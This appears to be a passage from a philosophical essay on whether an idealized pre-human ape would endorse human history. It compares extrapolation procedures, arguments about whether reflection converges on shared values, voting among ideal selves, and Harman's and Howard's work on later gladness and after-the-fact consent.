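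Yudkowsky doesn't say how much faster approval should weaken. If, for illustration, each step of distance halved the weight of an approval and reduced the weight of an objection by 10%, then after ten steps the approval would keep about 0.1% of its original weight and the objection about 35%.

The difference arises because ruling out one narrow possibility leaves nearly everything else open, while steering towards one closes off the rest. If the warning about cheesecakes is mistaken, people have kept some cheesecakes for nothing, but if the recommendation is mistaken, they have wasted much of their lives on cheesecake.

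This is a sensible precaution for a machine that is about to act on people's wishes, but applying it to the ape requires other reasons, because the ape isn't going to act on anything and most of the history it is judging is over. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky also worries that demanding so much agreement would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt, so he suggests that the initial version of CEV may not need the rule, though CEV might adopt it later.

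There are some. A surveyor who finds dry rot in the cellar can advise against buying a house without going upstairs, whereas a surveyor who recommends it should have looked at every floor. An objection to part of human history can likewise rest on one thing that the ape understands, while an endorsement of the whole requires it to have understood everything important. Another reason is that the humans who run the extrapolation are judging their own species, so an objection is less likely to be wishful thinking. (This isn't true of everyone, since some people rather enjoy hearing humanity denounced.)

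Suppose the extrapolated ape approves of particle physics and objects to the trade in infant chimpanzees, in which poachers often kill the mother to get the infant. The original ape couldn't have understood particle physics at all, so the approval depends on a great deal of added intelligence and tells us little about what the ape cared about. But a pre-human mother would need little added intelligence to understand that another mother is dying while somebody takes her infant. If she cared at all about apes outside her group, she could have had a similar objection herself. The objection also concerns something that people still do and could stop doing.

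But the difference in this example comes mostly from distance. The ape's approval of children surviving is also at a short distance, so it deserves as much trust as the objection to the trade. Yudkowsky's rule makes an additional difference only when both verdicts are remote. If the extrapolated ape were horrified by music and couldn't explain why to us or to its former self, the rule would give that horror some weight, and it isn't clear that the horror should have any.

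The rule also works badly on history as a whole. With the illustrative rates above, an objection at ten steps would outweigh an approval about 350 times as strong. Any long history contains something to object to, so the rule would tend to condemn all of them, including one in which the descendants stayed in the forest and kept killing their neighbours' infants. The extrapolated ape's objection to cages is therefore evidence that it wouldn't have endorsed the cages, but much weaker evidence that it would have preferred to have no human descendants. It might well also object to getting rid of eight billion of its descendants in order to get rid of the cages.

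## How the verdict depends on the reasoning assumed

An ape that objects to the cages but wants to keep its eight billion descendants has to weigh one against the other. If its starting values don't determine the weights, whatever somebody added to its mind will. The commenter who gave the careful answer in *Is AI risk assessment too anthropocentric* suspected something like this. We can see how it could happen by putting the same ape through several procedures and keeping everything else fixed.

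### One ape, three procedures

Suppose only three features of human history matter to the verdict. The ape's descendants are numerous and fairly safe, which scores +6. They have harmed other apes, which scores −8. They have also produced goods that no ape can conceive, such as astronomy and the *Iliad*, which score +5. A history without capable descendants scores 0. Each score measures how large a feature is, and its weight measures how much the extrapolated ape cares about it. These numbers are illustrative.

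The ape starts with the same values each time. It cares a great deal about its young, minds a little when apes it doesn't know are in distress, and enjoys drumming on tree roots. Three teams then extrapolate it:

- One team gives the ape the facts of human history and enough intelligence to understand them. Its concern for its young extends to its descendants, and its concern for other apes stays faint. Call the result the informed ape.
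- Another team does the same, but also has the ape reflect that a stranger's pain feels much like its own, until it cares about all apes equally. This is the impartial ape.
- The last team does all of that and then has the ape spend years among human goods until it appreciates them. This is the cultured ape.

| Extrapolated ape | Weight on descendants (+6) | Weight on harm to other apes (−8) | Weight on human goods (+5) | Total | Verdict |
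| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 6 − 2 + 0 = +4 | Endorse |
| Impartial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 − 8 + 0 = −2 | Reject |
| Cultured | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 − 8 + 5 = +3 | Endorse |

The verdict reverses twice, although the ape starts with the same values and judges the same history each time. Each team has a decent defence. The informed ape's team can say it added only what the ape needed to see its descendants accurately. The impartial ape's team can say the ape already minded other apes' distress and just hadn't thought it through. The cultured ape's team can say the ape shouldn't judge poems until it can follow them, because nobody should.

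If h is the weight on harm to other apes and g is the weight on human goods, the ape endorses history when 6 + 5g is greater than 8h. An ape that gives no weight to human goods (g = 0) rejects history once h passes 0.75. A fully impartial ape (h = 1) endorses history once g passes 0.4, which is less than half the weight the cultured ape gives to human goods. If a fourth team added the human goods but left out the impartial concern, its ape would endorse history most strongly, at +9.

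The double reversal also depends on the scores. With the other two scores unchanged, it happens only if the harm to other apes is greater than 6 and less than 11. At 4, all three apes would endorse history, and at 30, all three would reject it. So the example shows only that a verdict *can* depend on the procedure.

### When a verdict is determinate

The ape's verdict on something its descendants did is determinate only if every acceptable procedure for reasoning from the ape's values leads to the same answer.

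If all three procedures are acceptable, the ape has no determinate verdict on human history as a whole, but it does have one on parts of it. All three versions of the ape count their descendants' numbers and safety fully in history's favour. They also all count the harm to other apes against it, and disagree only about how much that harm matters.

Many philosophers treat vague words in much the same way. A man with no hair is bald wherever one reasonably draws the line, but a man with thinning hair is bald only on some ways of drawing it. We don't conclude from the second case that "bald" is meaningless. Likewise, if the ape's verdict on the whole of history is indeterminate, the question about outcomes isn't necessarily meaningless, because parts of it may have clear answers.

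Unlike a majority, unanimity doesn't depend on how the procedures are counted. That is a reason to require every procedure to agree, even though this might seem too strict when two teams out of three got an endorsement. There is no natural way to count procedures. Someone could split the impartial procedure into a hundred versions that differ only in the order in which the ape learns about various wars, and then 100 procedures out of 102 would lead the ape to reject human history.

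The verdict depends on which reasoning procedures belong in A, the set of acceptable ones. The ancestors would determinately endorse what their descendants did if the impartial procedure is unacceptable, and would determinately reject it if that procedure is the only acceptable one.

### Who decides which procedures are acceptable

Some procedures are easy to exclude, such as replacing the ape with a potted plant or lying to it about what its descendants did. *Position* (2026), a paper about what AI systems should aim at, argues that the idea of extrapolation already presupposes accuracy and competence. These help with almost any goal, so requiring them is "an objectivity of means, not of ends". This seems right, and the accuracy requirement rules out any team that leaves the ape with false beliefs. But all three of our teams got the facts right, so that requirement doesn't help us choose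 between them.

Humans could choose the procedure, but their conduct is being judged. The real ape has no opinion about procedures. Each of the three extrapolated apes would probably approve of the procedure that produced it. The informed ape might regard impartial concern as a kind of injury that would make it betray its own children for strangers. The impartial ape would find the informed ape callous, and the cultured ape would think both of the others were missing a great deal. An ape's approval is too easy a test for a procedure to pass, because even an ape brainwashed into loving public executions would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

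Breaking the tie by working out which procedure the ape *would* choose if it understood the options requires another extrapolation, which needs a procedure of its own. If p₁ delivers the verdict on history and p₂ selects p₁, then a third procedure has to select p₂, and so on without end. Writers in many fields say that we should respect the preferences people would have with full information, rational reflection, no pressure and enough time. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) traces this regress to the fact that these requirements are themselves preferences about preferences. A person usually has a few of those, such as a wish to be less influenced by anger, but an ape that has none gives us no basis for choosing even the first procedure.

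It is also hard to decide where the reasoning should stop. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would settle on after a thousand years of careful thought, but he immediately wants to ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Any limit might leave in a mistake that a longer process would have caught.

This regress is harmless when the candidate procedures agree. Nobody needs a theory of procedures to tell Railton's traveller Lonnie that he is dehydrated, because any sensible procedure would include telling him. The regress matters for the ape because the three teams disagree, and none of them can appeal to anything the others have to accept.

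A thought experiment of Yudkowsky's might narrow the disagreement. He imagines terrorists who are writing a powerful AI and fear that they may be mistaken about what is good. He asks what advice he would give them, knowing that he can't tell them to adopt his values, and then tries to follow that advice himself. We could do the same with two people who run the extrapolation, one hoping that the ape will praise humanity and the other hoping that it will condemn us. Each would advise the other to give the ape all the facts and to settle the procedure before seeing the verdict. That would prevent a good deal of cheating. But they might still disagree about impartial concern, since one could sincerely believe that any thoughtful ape would arrive at it, and the other that it was human morality somebody had added to the ape.

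### Why more reasoning may not settle it

The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. Sound deliberation corrects mistakes, so a man who thinks a glass of petrol is gin has no reason to drink it. But Williams also let deliberation include imagination, because picturing something vividly can create or destroy a desire, and he thought there was no sharp boundary between this kind of reasoning and inspiration or conversion. Our teams disagree about that boundary, and so about whether the ape has drawn a conclusion or undergone a conversion when its weight on strangers goes from 0.25 to 1. If Williams is right, there may be no fact of the matter. He was content for statements about people's reasons to be somewhat vague, but the vagueness is more of a problem here because it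 affects whether our verdict is positive or negative.

Connie Rosati doubts that the fully informed adviser in theories like Railton's can serve its purpose. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes two arguments, one of which is about authority. Suppose a tactless woman keeps telling her friends about their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp how this feels to them, but the woman herself may lack it. She may then be no more moved by what her adviser wants than a person who hates chocolate is by an imaginary self who craves it. Similarly, the real ape may be unmoved by its impartial counterpart's wish that it care about strangers, because it mostly doesn't care about them.

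Rosati also argues that someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to have, and that each life takes a certain sort of person to appreciate fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality left on which to base a preference. The cultured ape has an extreme version of this problem, because it has to appreciate the forest as an ape does and a symphony as a human does, and then say which history it prefers.

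Norlin objects that Rosati hasn't shown such an adviser to be impossible, only that imagining one is troublesome. He also suggests that she might accept a weaker theory, in which the adviser knows everything the person is *capable* of knowing. This amendment is sensible for people, but for a pre-human ape it would exclude nearly everything about human history and leave "no verdict". Beaulieu defends the original theory in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. Rosati complains that the theory identifies people with their current motivations, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu answers that the ideals can count among the motivations. This answer only helps if the creature has ideals, and we have no evidence that the ape did.

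Norlin compares theories of this kind to the standard account of colour, in which something is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. We can specify the conditions for colour because people agree well enough about what ordinary daylight is, but no one has identified the equivalent conditions for an ape judging the Industrial Revolution.

Sobel's paper, as summarised in *Against utilitarianism*, adds a problem about time that he calls "too many voices". People's outlooks change over their lives, so idealizing the same person at twenty and at sixty might produce two advisers who disagree. An ape mother with a newborn and the same ape in old age might likewise give different verdicts, even if both were idealized in the same way. We could use a single moment of her life, but the choice of moment would be hard to justify. We could claim that every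 moment would lead to the same verdict, but that needs evidence. Or we could combine the verdicts, but that needs a way to weigh them against each other. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the general difficulty as finding a stable standard when the preferences that set it aren't stable.

One philosopher uses a woman called Greenie as an example of an agent with many ideal selves. She wants health, happiness, close relationships, an interesting life and, above all, to protect the environment. Fully informed and consistent versions of her include a marine biologist, a climate scientist, an investor in green technology, and a violent eco-terrorist who finds her work meaningful and loves her comrades. The terrorist and the biologist started from the same wants, yet each would be horrified by the other. The philosopher thinks that more information or greater consistency wouldn't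 settle which of them is right about how Greenie should live.

I think the most promising way to choose between the three apes is to prefer whichever ideal self is closest to the actual person. This would favour the informed ape, whose team did the least to it. But closeness is hard to measure. If we count how many of the ape's original wants survive, all three tie, because the teams only added things and the cultured ape still loves its young. If we look at how strongly the ape feels about strangers, the informed ape is closest. Greenie's inventor also asks why closeness should matter at all. We idealize people because their actual outlook is ignorant and confused, so it would be odd to give special authority to the ideal self that most resembles it.

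Carlsmith's doubts are the most general. He argues that if facts alone can't tell us what to want for its own sake, then even complete information won't resolve a conflict between two things we want for their own sakes. He also expects the order in which we learn things to matter. Suppose that a novel with no falsehoods or bad arguments turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about this has to decide whether an ideal procedure would include reading it, and will answer differently before and after reading it. The order in which the ape learns things raises the same difficulty. If it watches poachers shoot a mother for her infant and then hears its first string quartet, it may hear the music as the work of a species that shoots mothers. If it spends ten years with the music first, it may regard the poachers as an aberration. Apes taught in different orders may therefore reach different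 verdicts, even after they have all seen everything.

Carlsmith also asks if someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog should consult a godlike being grown from the dog's mind. Most people would hesitate, and a being grown from a pre-human ape's mind isn't obviously a better authority on apes than that being would be on dogs. He concludes that no hypothetical self is authoritative until we choose to defer to it, so at some point we have to make up our own minds. The ape can't do that about human history, and if humans decide which extrapolated ape to listen to, their decision reflects human judgment.

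### The case for convergence

The teams' results may differ only because they stopped too soon. The informed ape cares about a stranger's pain a quarter as much as its own family's, and perhaps it hasn't yet asked itself why. Human philosophers have failed to agree about such questions, but they have had only a few thousand years and short lives in which to think about them. If every procedure would reach the same weights after enough thought, the ape has a determinate verdict, and the table shows the results of three unfinished extrapolations.

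The philosopher Michael Smith gives a reason to expect this. He agrees with Williams that deliberation can create and destroy desires, but he thinks it does so mainly when people look for a systematic justification for what they want. Someone who wants to help her sister, her neighbour and an old friend may notice that a general desire to help people in need would make sense of all three desires. If she adopts it, she will want to help strangers too. Smith believes that fully rational agents would all end up wanting the same things done in the same circumstances, and that we assume this when we talk about reasons. People who argue about whether there is a reason to keep a promise don't think they are comparing tastes. He also finds some encouragement in how often moral argument has led people to agree.

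If Smith is right, our three teams would eventually reach the same verdict, and so would a team that started with one of Darwin's hive bees. We can't learn from his argument what that verdict would be, but we can guess how the ape might reach it. The ape feeds its infant, grooms its sister and stands by its ally in a fight, and a general wish for apes in need to get help would make sense of all of these. But a wish for its own line to prosper would do so almost as well, since allies help its line. That wish is also perfectly general, and it leaves strangers out. Smith would have to show that unifying the ape's wants under this wish is less rational than unifying them under the wish for apes in need to get help.

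Street's "ideally coherent eccentrics" directly challenge the claim that rational agents all converge. One of them is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants only to make others suffer as much as possible. As Carlsmith explains in *Subjectivism and moral authority*, we are to suppose that this Caligula would still want this after ideal reflection. If such a person is possible, the convergence claim is false.

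The ape's verdict could be determinate even if Smith is wrong. Smith's view requires all rational agents to agree, while the determinacy test requires only that the acceptable procedures give the same verdict for one ape. Caligula passes that test, because any procedure that leaves him an ideally coherent Caligula will have him approve of torture. Street's eccentrics show that verdicts can depend on starting values, which is a different problem from dependence on the procedure. This matters for the ape mainly because its starting values are so unclear. A creature that cared about offspring as such and one that cared only about infants it had carried could each become fully coherent, and no one can say which the real ape was more like.

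Moral realists have a stronger argument for convergence, because they think someone with eccentric aims is missing something. Their favourite example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on Wednesday. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that if he were fully rational he would see that the day of the week has no bearing on how bad a pain is, and that a mind vastly more intelligent than ours would likewise give up arbitrary aims.

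This could apply quite directly to the ape, which minds pain much more when the sufferer smells familiar. Smell seems as irrelevant to how bad a pain is as the day of the week, so enough intelligence might raise the weight the ape gives strangers from 0.25 to 1. If knowledge and beauty are good in themselves, it would also move the ape's weight on human goods to the correct value. Realists can also answer Street's worry that natural selection did not favour moral beliefs for being true. It did not favour knowledge of number theory either, but it did favour a general ability to reason, which people then used to discover truths about prime numbers that never helped anyone to have children.

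I find this a serious argument, but the Tuesday case applies less well to the ape than it first seems to. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Street's reply to Parfit, including a version of the case in which the man's preferences change at midnight. On Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. Street observes that his earlier selves and his Tuesday selves are in effect at war. The post argues for a different interpretation, but in this version we can explain what has gone wrong without mentioning moral truths, because the man will come to hate his own decision. The ape will never be the stranger whose pain it ignores, so it will have no such regret. Realists could say that *whose* pain it is matters as little as *when* it happens. But plenty of realists think that parents have special reasons to care about their own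 children, and on their view the correct weight on strangers might be well below 1.

Realists also need the ape to care about what it discovers. Carlsmith points out that adding one true set of values to a world of creatures who want different things lets us say which of them are mistaken, but doesn't explain why the true values bind the creatures who don't share them. An ape might learn that strangers' pain is very bad and remain unmoved. It would know the correct verdict on human history without endorsing it. Some realists think that nobody can fully grasp that something is bad without minding it to some extent, which would solve the problem. Other realists would have to let the procedure make the ape care, and the teams could then disagree about how much.

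Constitutivists hope to get convergence without independent moral facts. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivisim Support?* (2016) defines constitutivism as the claim that moral reasons or norms follow from the nature of agency. It leaves aside whether this is true and examines which moral requirements would follow. If being an agent commits you to respecting other agents, for example, then any procedure that made the ape able to understand the question would also give it that commitment. The ape might then have a determinate objection to cages, as long as chimpanzees count as agents. But the overall verdict depends on weights, such as how much astronomy makes up for one cage, and the nature of agency seems much less likely to fix those.

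If moral realism is true, and understanding moral truths makes a creature care about them, the ape probably has a determinate verdict, though we may have no idea what it is. Without some assumption like this, there is little reason to expect that longer thought would lead the three teams to agree. The informed ape and the impartial ape could both be consistent and know all the facts, and still disagree.

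### Letting the ape choose, vote or revise

Greenie's inventor thinks Greenie can escape her predicament by choosing. Her ideal selves are equally well informed and equally coherent, so she makes no mistake whichever one she trusts with her life. The right self is therefore the one the actual Greenie would choose if she could see them all. Although she is the ignorant person we wanted to improve on, she can make this choice because the idealization has already removed the options that depend on ignorance. People do something similar when they turn down a job because they dislike the person it would make them.

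This is a reasonable proposal for people, but an ape can't use it. It couldn't understand how the informed, impartial and cultured apes differ without most of the intelligence that the teams added. The teams could let the real ape meet all three and see which one it sat beside, but it would probably pick the one that groomed it best, so we couldn't use its choice to decide which kind of reasoning to assume.

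In a parliament of extrapolated selves, each extrapolated ape gets a vote, and their collective decision counts as the ape's verdict. An advantage of this method is that the real ape doesn't have to do anything. Greenie's inventor objects that people may not feel moved by the result of a complicated vote among strangers who reached their conclusions for incompatible reasons. That is a fair objection to a theory about how people should live, but it matters less here because nobody is asking the ape to act on the result.

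But the result depends on the voting rule. Suppose the three apes choose between actual history, a history in which their clever descendants stayed in small bands, and one with no clever descendants. The informed and cultured apes might both rank these in that order. The impartial ape might put small bands first and actual history last. If each ape votes only for its first choice, actual history wins by two to one. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, actual history and small bands tie on four points each.

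The result also depends on who votes. If a second impartial ape joins, the simple vote is tied and small bands win the Borda count six points to four. There is no obvious number of impartial apes to include, for the same reason that there is no natural way to count procedures.

One could also average the selves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's theory, in which people whose values change over time decide by taking a weighted average of their different selves' utility functions. With equal weights, our three apes average about +1.7, which is an endorsement. The verdict turns negative if the impartial ape gets more than about 64% of the weight and the informed and cultured apes split the rest equally. The averaged verdict is therefore fairly robust in this example, but somebody still has to set the weights.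 The paper also warns that relying on the judgement of future selves is questionable if someone may have unduly influenced them, which could apply here because all three apes got their judgement from a team of humans.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to have the programmers' first version of the procedure replace itself with one that people would prefer. But he insists that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so the first version must already work well enough to answer very hard questions. He also admits that different first versions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard.

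Of the three repairs, this one gives the ape the largest role, because a team keeps asking it whether it would like to care about strangers more or less, and adjusts it until it wants no further change. Suppose, for illustration, that an ape whose weight on strangers is above 0.3 wants to care more, and one whose weight is below 0.3 wants to care less. The informed ape starts at 0.25, so its weight falls to 0, and its verdict on history is +6 if it has no appreciation of human goods. If the team happens to show it a film about an orphaned chimpanzee first, and this raises its starting weight to 0.35, the weight rises to 1 and the verdict is −2. In both cases, the ape ends up content with how it reasons.

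Yudkowsky accepts that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the whole future, and he doesn't much mind which final version people reach, provided that it gives them a nice place to live. His AI could also compare the possible endpoints, in case one was obviously the best. But he wants a good future, and several different futures might be good. Someone who asks whether the ape would endorse human history can't treat yes and no as equally good answers. To pick one endpoint as the better version of the ape, they would need a standard that the ape hasn't supplied.

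## Whether approval counts when the change itself produced it

If a team keeps adjusting an ape until it wants no further change, the ape will end up content with how it reasons, so we learn very little from its contentment. We may also learn little from its approval of human history. Suppose "given enough intelligence" means giving the ape human language, a human memory and a human appetite for stories. The result is a human, so its approval would show only that one more human approves of human history, which we could learn by asking people who already exist.

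This circularity worry is more serious for some procedures than for others. When the cultured ape counts the *Iliad* in history's favour, it is partly repeating what its team taught it, whereas the informed ape cared about its young before anyone touched it. A human mind doesn't guarantee approval either, since plenty of humans are appalled by what humans have done. But if a human-minded ape condemned us, that would be just as much a human verdict. (Carlsmith's doubt about whether any hypothetical self has authority over us is separate, since it would apply even to an ape with no human tastes at all.)

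The worry also applies to real people. The newcomer who asked whether apes should have allowed human evolution observed that most humans are glad it happened. But evolution produced those humans and their capacity to be glad, just as a team's additions produce the approval in the thought experiment. In both cases, the approval offered as a reason for the change exists only because of the change.

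### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often reason like this about their own lives. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. She then imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that she would love the child and never wish it away, so she would be glad she had it, and she concludes that she should conceive now. The girl's reasoning has the same form as Harman's, but it looks terrible while Harman's looks excellent.

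Harman thinks it is entirely reasonable for the young mother to prefer the world that contains her son. She may still see that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. Harman agrees that some gladness is foolish, such as that of someone who takes a drug that ruins her life and makes her delighted that she took it, but the young mother isn't deluded in this way.

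The mistake must then be in the move from the later preference to the earlier one. Harman spells the reasoning out roughly like this:

1. I will later prefer to have done this, and my preference will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
2. If I can foresee that I will reasonably prefer something, and that I will be no worse informed and no worse a judge by then, I should prefer it now.
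3. So I should now prefer to do it.
4. So I should do it.

She calls the principle in the second step "Reflection for Desires" and argues that it is false. The matching principle for beliefs is more plausible. If you know that tomorrow you will reasonably believe the bridge is unsafe, and that you will be at least as well informed then, you may as well believe it today. In forming beliefs, we always aim at the truth, which stays the same, so we can treat our later selves as experts. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change without any new information, because the people we love change. At fourteen the girl has no son, so she doesn't have the love for him that could make it reasonable to prefer the worse life.

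The same reasoning can also support both options. If the girl waits and has a different child, Tommy, in her twenties, she will be glad about that too. Asking which choice would make her gladder doesn't help, because people can be gladder about the worse choice. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and barely enough money, and whose family would all be considerably worse off if she had a fifth. If Mary has the child, she will find the thought of its never having existed unbearable, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent.

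Harman's most controversial case concerns parents who are deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. They foresee that without it he will grow into a deaf adult whom they love as he is, and that they won't wish he had become someone else. Harman thinks this gives them no reason to refuse the implant. She also thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, rejects that claim, as do many deaf people, but the parents' reasoning is faulty either way. They would love their son as he was whether or not deafness had made his life worse, so their love isn't evidence of whether it had.

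Later gladness that comes from the merits of a choice can still be evidence that the choice was right. Harman will be glad she worked on her paper because finishing it matters more than seeing the film, which is also why she should work on it. Her gladness would be poor evidence if it came from love for someone the choice brought into existence, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have been.

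### Descendants who are glad to exist

Most people are glad about human evolution for the same reason the young mother is glad: they love their children and friends, none of whom would exist if the apes' descendants had stayed in the forest. In an abstract listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning*, Guy Kahane points out that even a minor change to the past would have altered the whole later sequence of births. So the gladness is reasonable, but a pre-human ape had no human children to love, and our being glad to exist gives it no more reason to have wanted us than the girl's future son gives her to conceive at fourteen.

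An ape that judges history afterwards might still have a reason to affirm it. In an abstract listed on PhilArchive, Kieran Setiya argues that people should often affirm an inadvisable decision to have a child once the child exists. He attributes the shift to the moral impact of the child's existence rather than to love or attachment. If he is right, an extrapolated ape looking back from today would have to consider the eight billion people who now exist, even if it felt nothing for them. It could reasonably affirm a history that it should have refused in advance.

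Timing can matter even when nobody has become attached to anything. Harman discusses an example of Parfit's in which you wake in hospital on Sunday, unable to remember whether you had a very painful operation on Saturday or are about to have a less painful one. You would probably hope that you had the more painful one, because then it would be over. But it would have been silly to choose that operation on Thursday, when both were still in the future. Harman thinks the Sunday preference may be perfectly reasonable, but that it doesn't show what you should have preferred on Thursday. Humans who are glad that their ancestors went through the difficult births are in a similar position, because the pain is over and was never going to be theirs. An ape deciding in advance would have to consider the pain its own daughters would go through.

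The extrapolated ape is more like another of Harman's characters, who is thinking of joining the army reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind being lazy, and she likes her habit of challenging authority. She foresees that the army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would then value those traits. Harman thinks this reason for joining fails in the same way as the girl's, though many people would call it a good one. The recruit would approve of her new traits by standards she had acquired along with them. If a team gives an ape human curiosity and then asks what it thinks of its curious descendants, the ape would be judging them in much the same way.

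### What the other descendants would say

Howard thinks Harman rejects too many appeals to later gladness. Piano lessons, schooling and camping trips all shape what a child comes to care about, and parents often defend them by saying that the child will be glad later. If gladness didn't count whenever a decision had helped to form the person who feels it, parents could use this defense for hardly anything important. Howard thinks the reasoning goes wrong because people predict the attitudes that would follow from one option and forget to consider the attitudes that would follow from the others.

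Howard's main example is an old clown from the Fratellini family who blessed his father on French television for having broken his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically, as a clown should. Even if the father had correctly predicted this gratitude, it wouldn't have justified what he did, and Howard thinks he could have seen why by considering both futures. If he breaks the boy's legs, the boy will probably be glad, but perhaps only because he has few other careers left and is making the best of it. If he doesn't, the boy will also be glad, and there will be no such doubt about why, so the father should leave the boy's legs alone.

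Howard says that in simpler cases, a decision on someone's behalf is justified if they would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. This test doesn't always favor one option. She thinks the deaf child would reasonably be glad either way, so his parents have to decide on other grounds.

Nobody decided to turn apes into humans, so there is no decision to justify, as there is with a parent. But Howard's point about evidence still applies. We would observe human gladness whether or not humans were the best thing that could have happened to the apes' line. To learn anything from it, we would have to know what the apes' other possible descendants would have thought.

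Suppose our ancestors had instead evolved into clever creatures who never left small bands, or into ones who became wise before they had the hands to build much (a variation on Davis's alternative species). Each species would presumably love its own children and be glad that its ancestors had not turned into us. If every possible species would be glad of how it turned out, the comparison is as inconclusive as it is for the deaf child. Human gladness would be informative only if some of the other species would have been sorry about how they turned out. A species that had fought a nuclear war might have been sorry, though even its survivors might be glad to have the children they had.

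Lineages that never became highly intelligent are harder to include. They would have no opinion about their own evolution, so a survey of descendants who are glad of how they evolved would leave them out and favour intelligence by default. Chimpanzees are one such lineage, descended from the same ape ancestor as humans. To learn their view of how they evolved, we would have to work out what they would think if they were more intelligent, and then ask again whether any approval came from them or from what we added.

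### Consent that comes afterwards

There is an older argument about whether a person's later acceptance of something can justify doing it to them. As Howard recounts, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin compares parents' paternalism to a wager that the child will come to see the wisdom of their restrictions, and he calls the child's later acceptance "future-oriented consent". John Rawls, by contrast, imagined a psychiatrist considering shock therapy that would replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another. The patient might later conscientiously endorse both the new belief and the treatment, but Rawls thought this was irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist may go ahead.

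The psychiatrist's defence seems circular. His justification for treating the patient is that she will be glad, and she will be glad because he treated her. Howard thinks Rawls is right if the treatment simply implants the approval. But if the patient instead came to hold new values over several years, and could give reasons for them other than the treatment, her approval would be worth something even though the treatment started the change.

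Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can consent to something that has already happened. Howard avoids this dispute by asking for endorsement instead of consent, and she distinguishes endorsement from being pleased with a result. If a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the child can enjoy the money and still think her father should never have gambled it.

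The team that extrapolates an ape is in an even worse position than the psychiatrist, because its members are human and the ape is judging human conduct. Bernard Williams considered a similar problem in politics. According to *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022), he held that people's acceptance of a justification for power shouldn't be the product of that same power. A government can't show that it is legitimate by pointing to citizens it has frightened or indoctrinated into agreeing. According to Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Williams proposed asking whether the citizens would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force. We could likewise ask whether the ape would still approve of human history if someone with no stake in the answer had chosen what to add to its mind. Nobody can run that experiment, but imagining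 it shows why it would be wrong to choose additions because they lead to a flattering verdict.

### Asking people who have tried it

A pre-human ape asked whether it wanted human descendants would have no idea what human life was like. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks people face a similar difficulty when they decide whether to have a child. In her view, nobody can know what being a parent is like before becoming one, so a decision based on what parenthood would be like can't be rational. Becoming a parent also often changes what people care about, so it is unclear whether they should consult the preferences they have now or the ones they would acquire.

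Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that people considering a transformative experience can ask those who have had it. If everyone who opens a mysterious box says the experience was wonderful and unlike anything they had expected, and they all seem to be living more fulfilling lives, you can rationally open it without being able to imagine what is inside. But you should ask them for their reasons. A father who says his life is better for having had children may just mean that he loves them. His testimony is much better evidence if he has thought about what he gained, what he lost and what else he might have done.

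So the ape could in principle rely on human testimony, as long as it discounted whatever came from mere attachment. Humans would still strongly approve of antibiotics after that discount. But the people who opened the box presumably had much the same idea of a good life as you do, whereas the ape would be taking advice from creatures who think it matters whether life is interesting. In an abstract listed on PhilArchive, Peter Baumann argues that when a big decision changes a person's standards of a good life, she may have no reason to choose one way or the other, because the options aren't comparable in the relevant sense. That seems too pessimistic about the ape's choice as a whole, since humans and apes both want their infants to live, but it may be right about whether an interesting life is worth the loss of a quiet one.

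### Changes that correct a mistake

We need a way to tell whether a change has improved someone's outlook or merely replaced it. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor asks whether the move from the old view to the new one corrects something that people who held the old view could recognise as their own mistake. He uses this test instead of looking for a neutral standard by which to judge both views.

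His simplest examples come from ordinary life. Joe isn't sure he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. Once he sees that people can, he knows he loves her. He trusts his new view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. Pete screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings out of a half-conscious feeling that the eldest is owed more. When he puts this feeling into words, he finds he doesn't believe it.

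The test also works for larger changes. Followers of Aristotle thought that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon, and they knew this was a problem. Galileo's successors could explain both the cannonball's motion and why the Aristotelians had been stuck. Nobody can give an equally good account of the reverse change, in which physicists start with inertia and discover that they had overlooked a need for constant pushing. Taylor takes this asymmetry as evidence that the change was a gain.

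Taylor takes much of this from Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre's *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (2012, first published in 1977) starts with people whose understanding of their own lives collapses, such as a man who believes his employers value him highly and is suddenly fired. Lutz's *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (2019) lists what MacIntyre thinks recovery from such a crisis requires. The new account has to solve the problem that caused the crisis, explain why the old account was open to that kind of failure, and fit both into a larger story that carries on from the old one.

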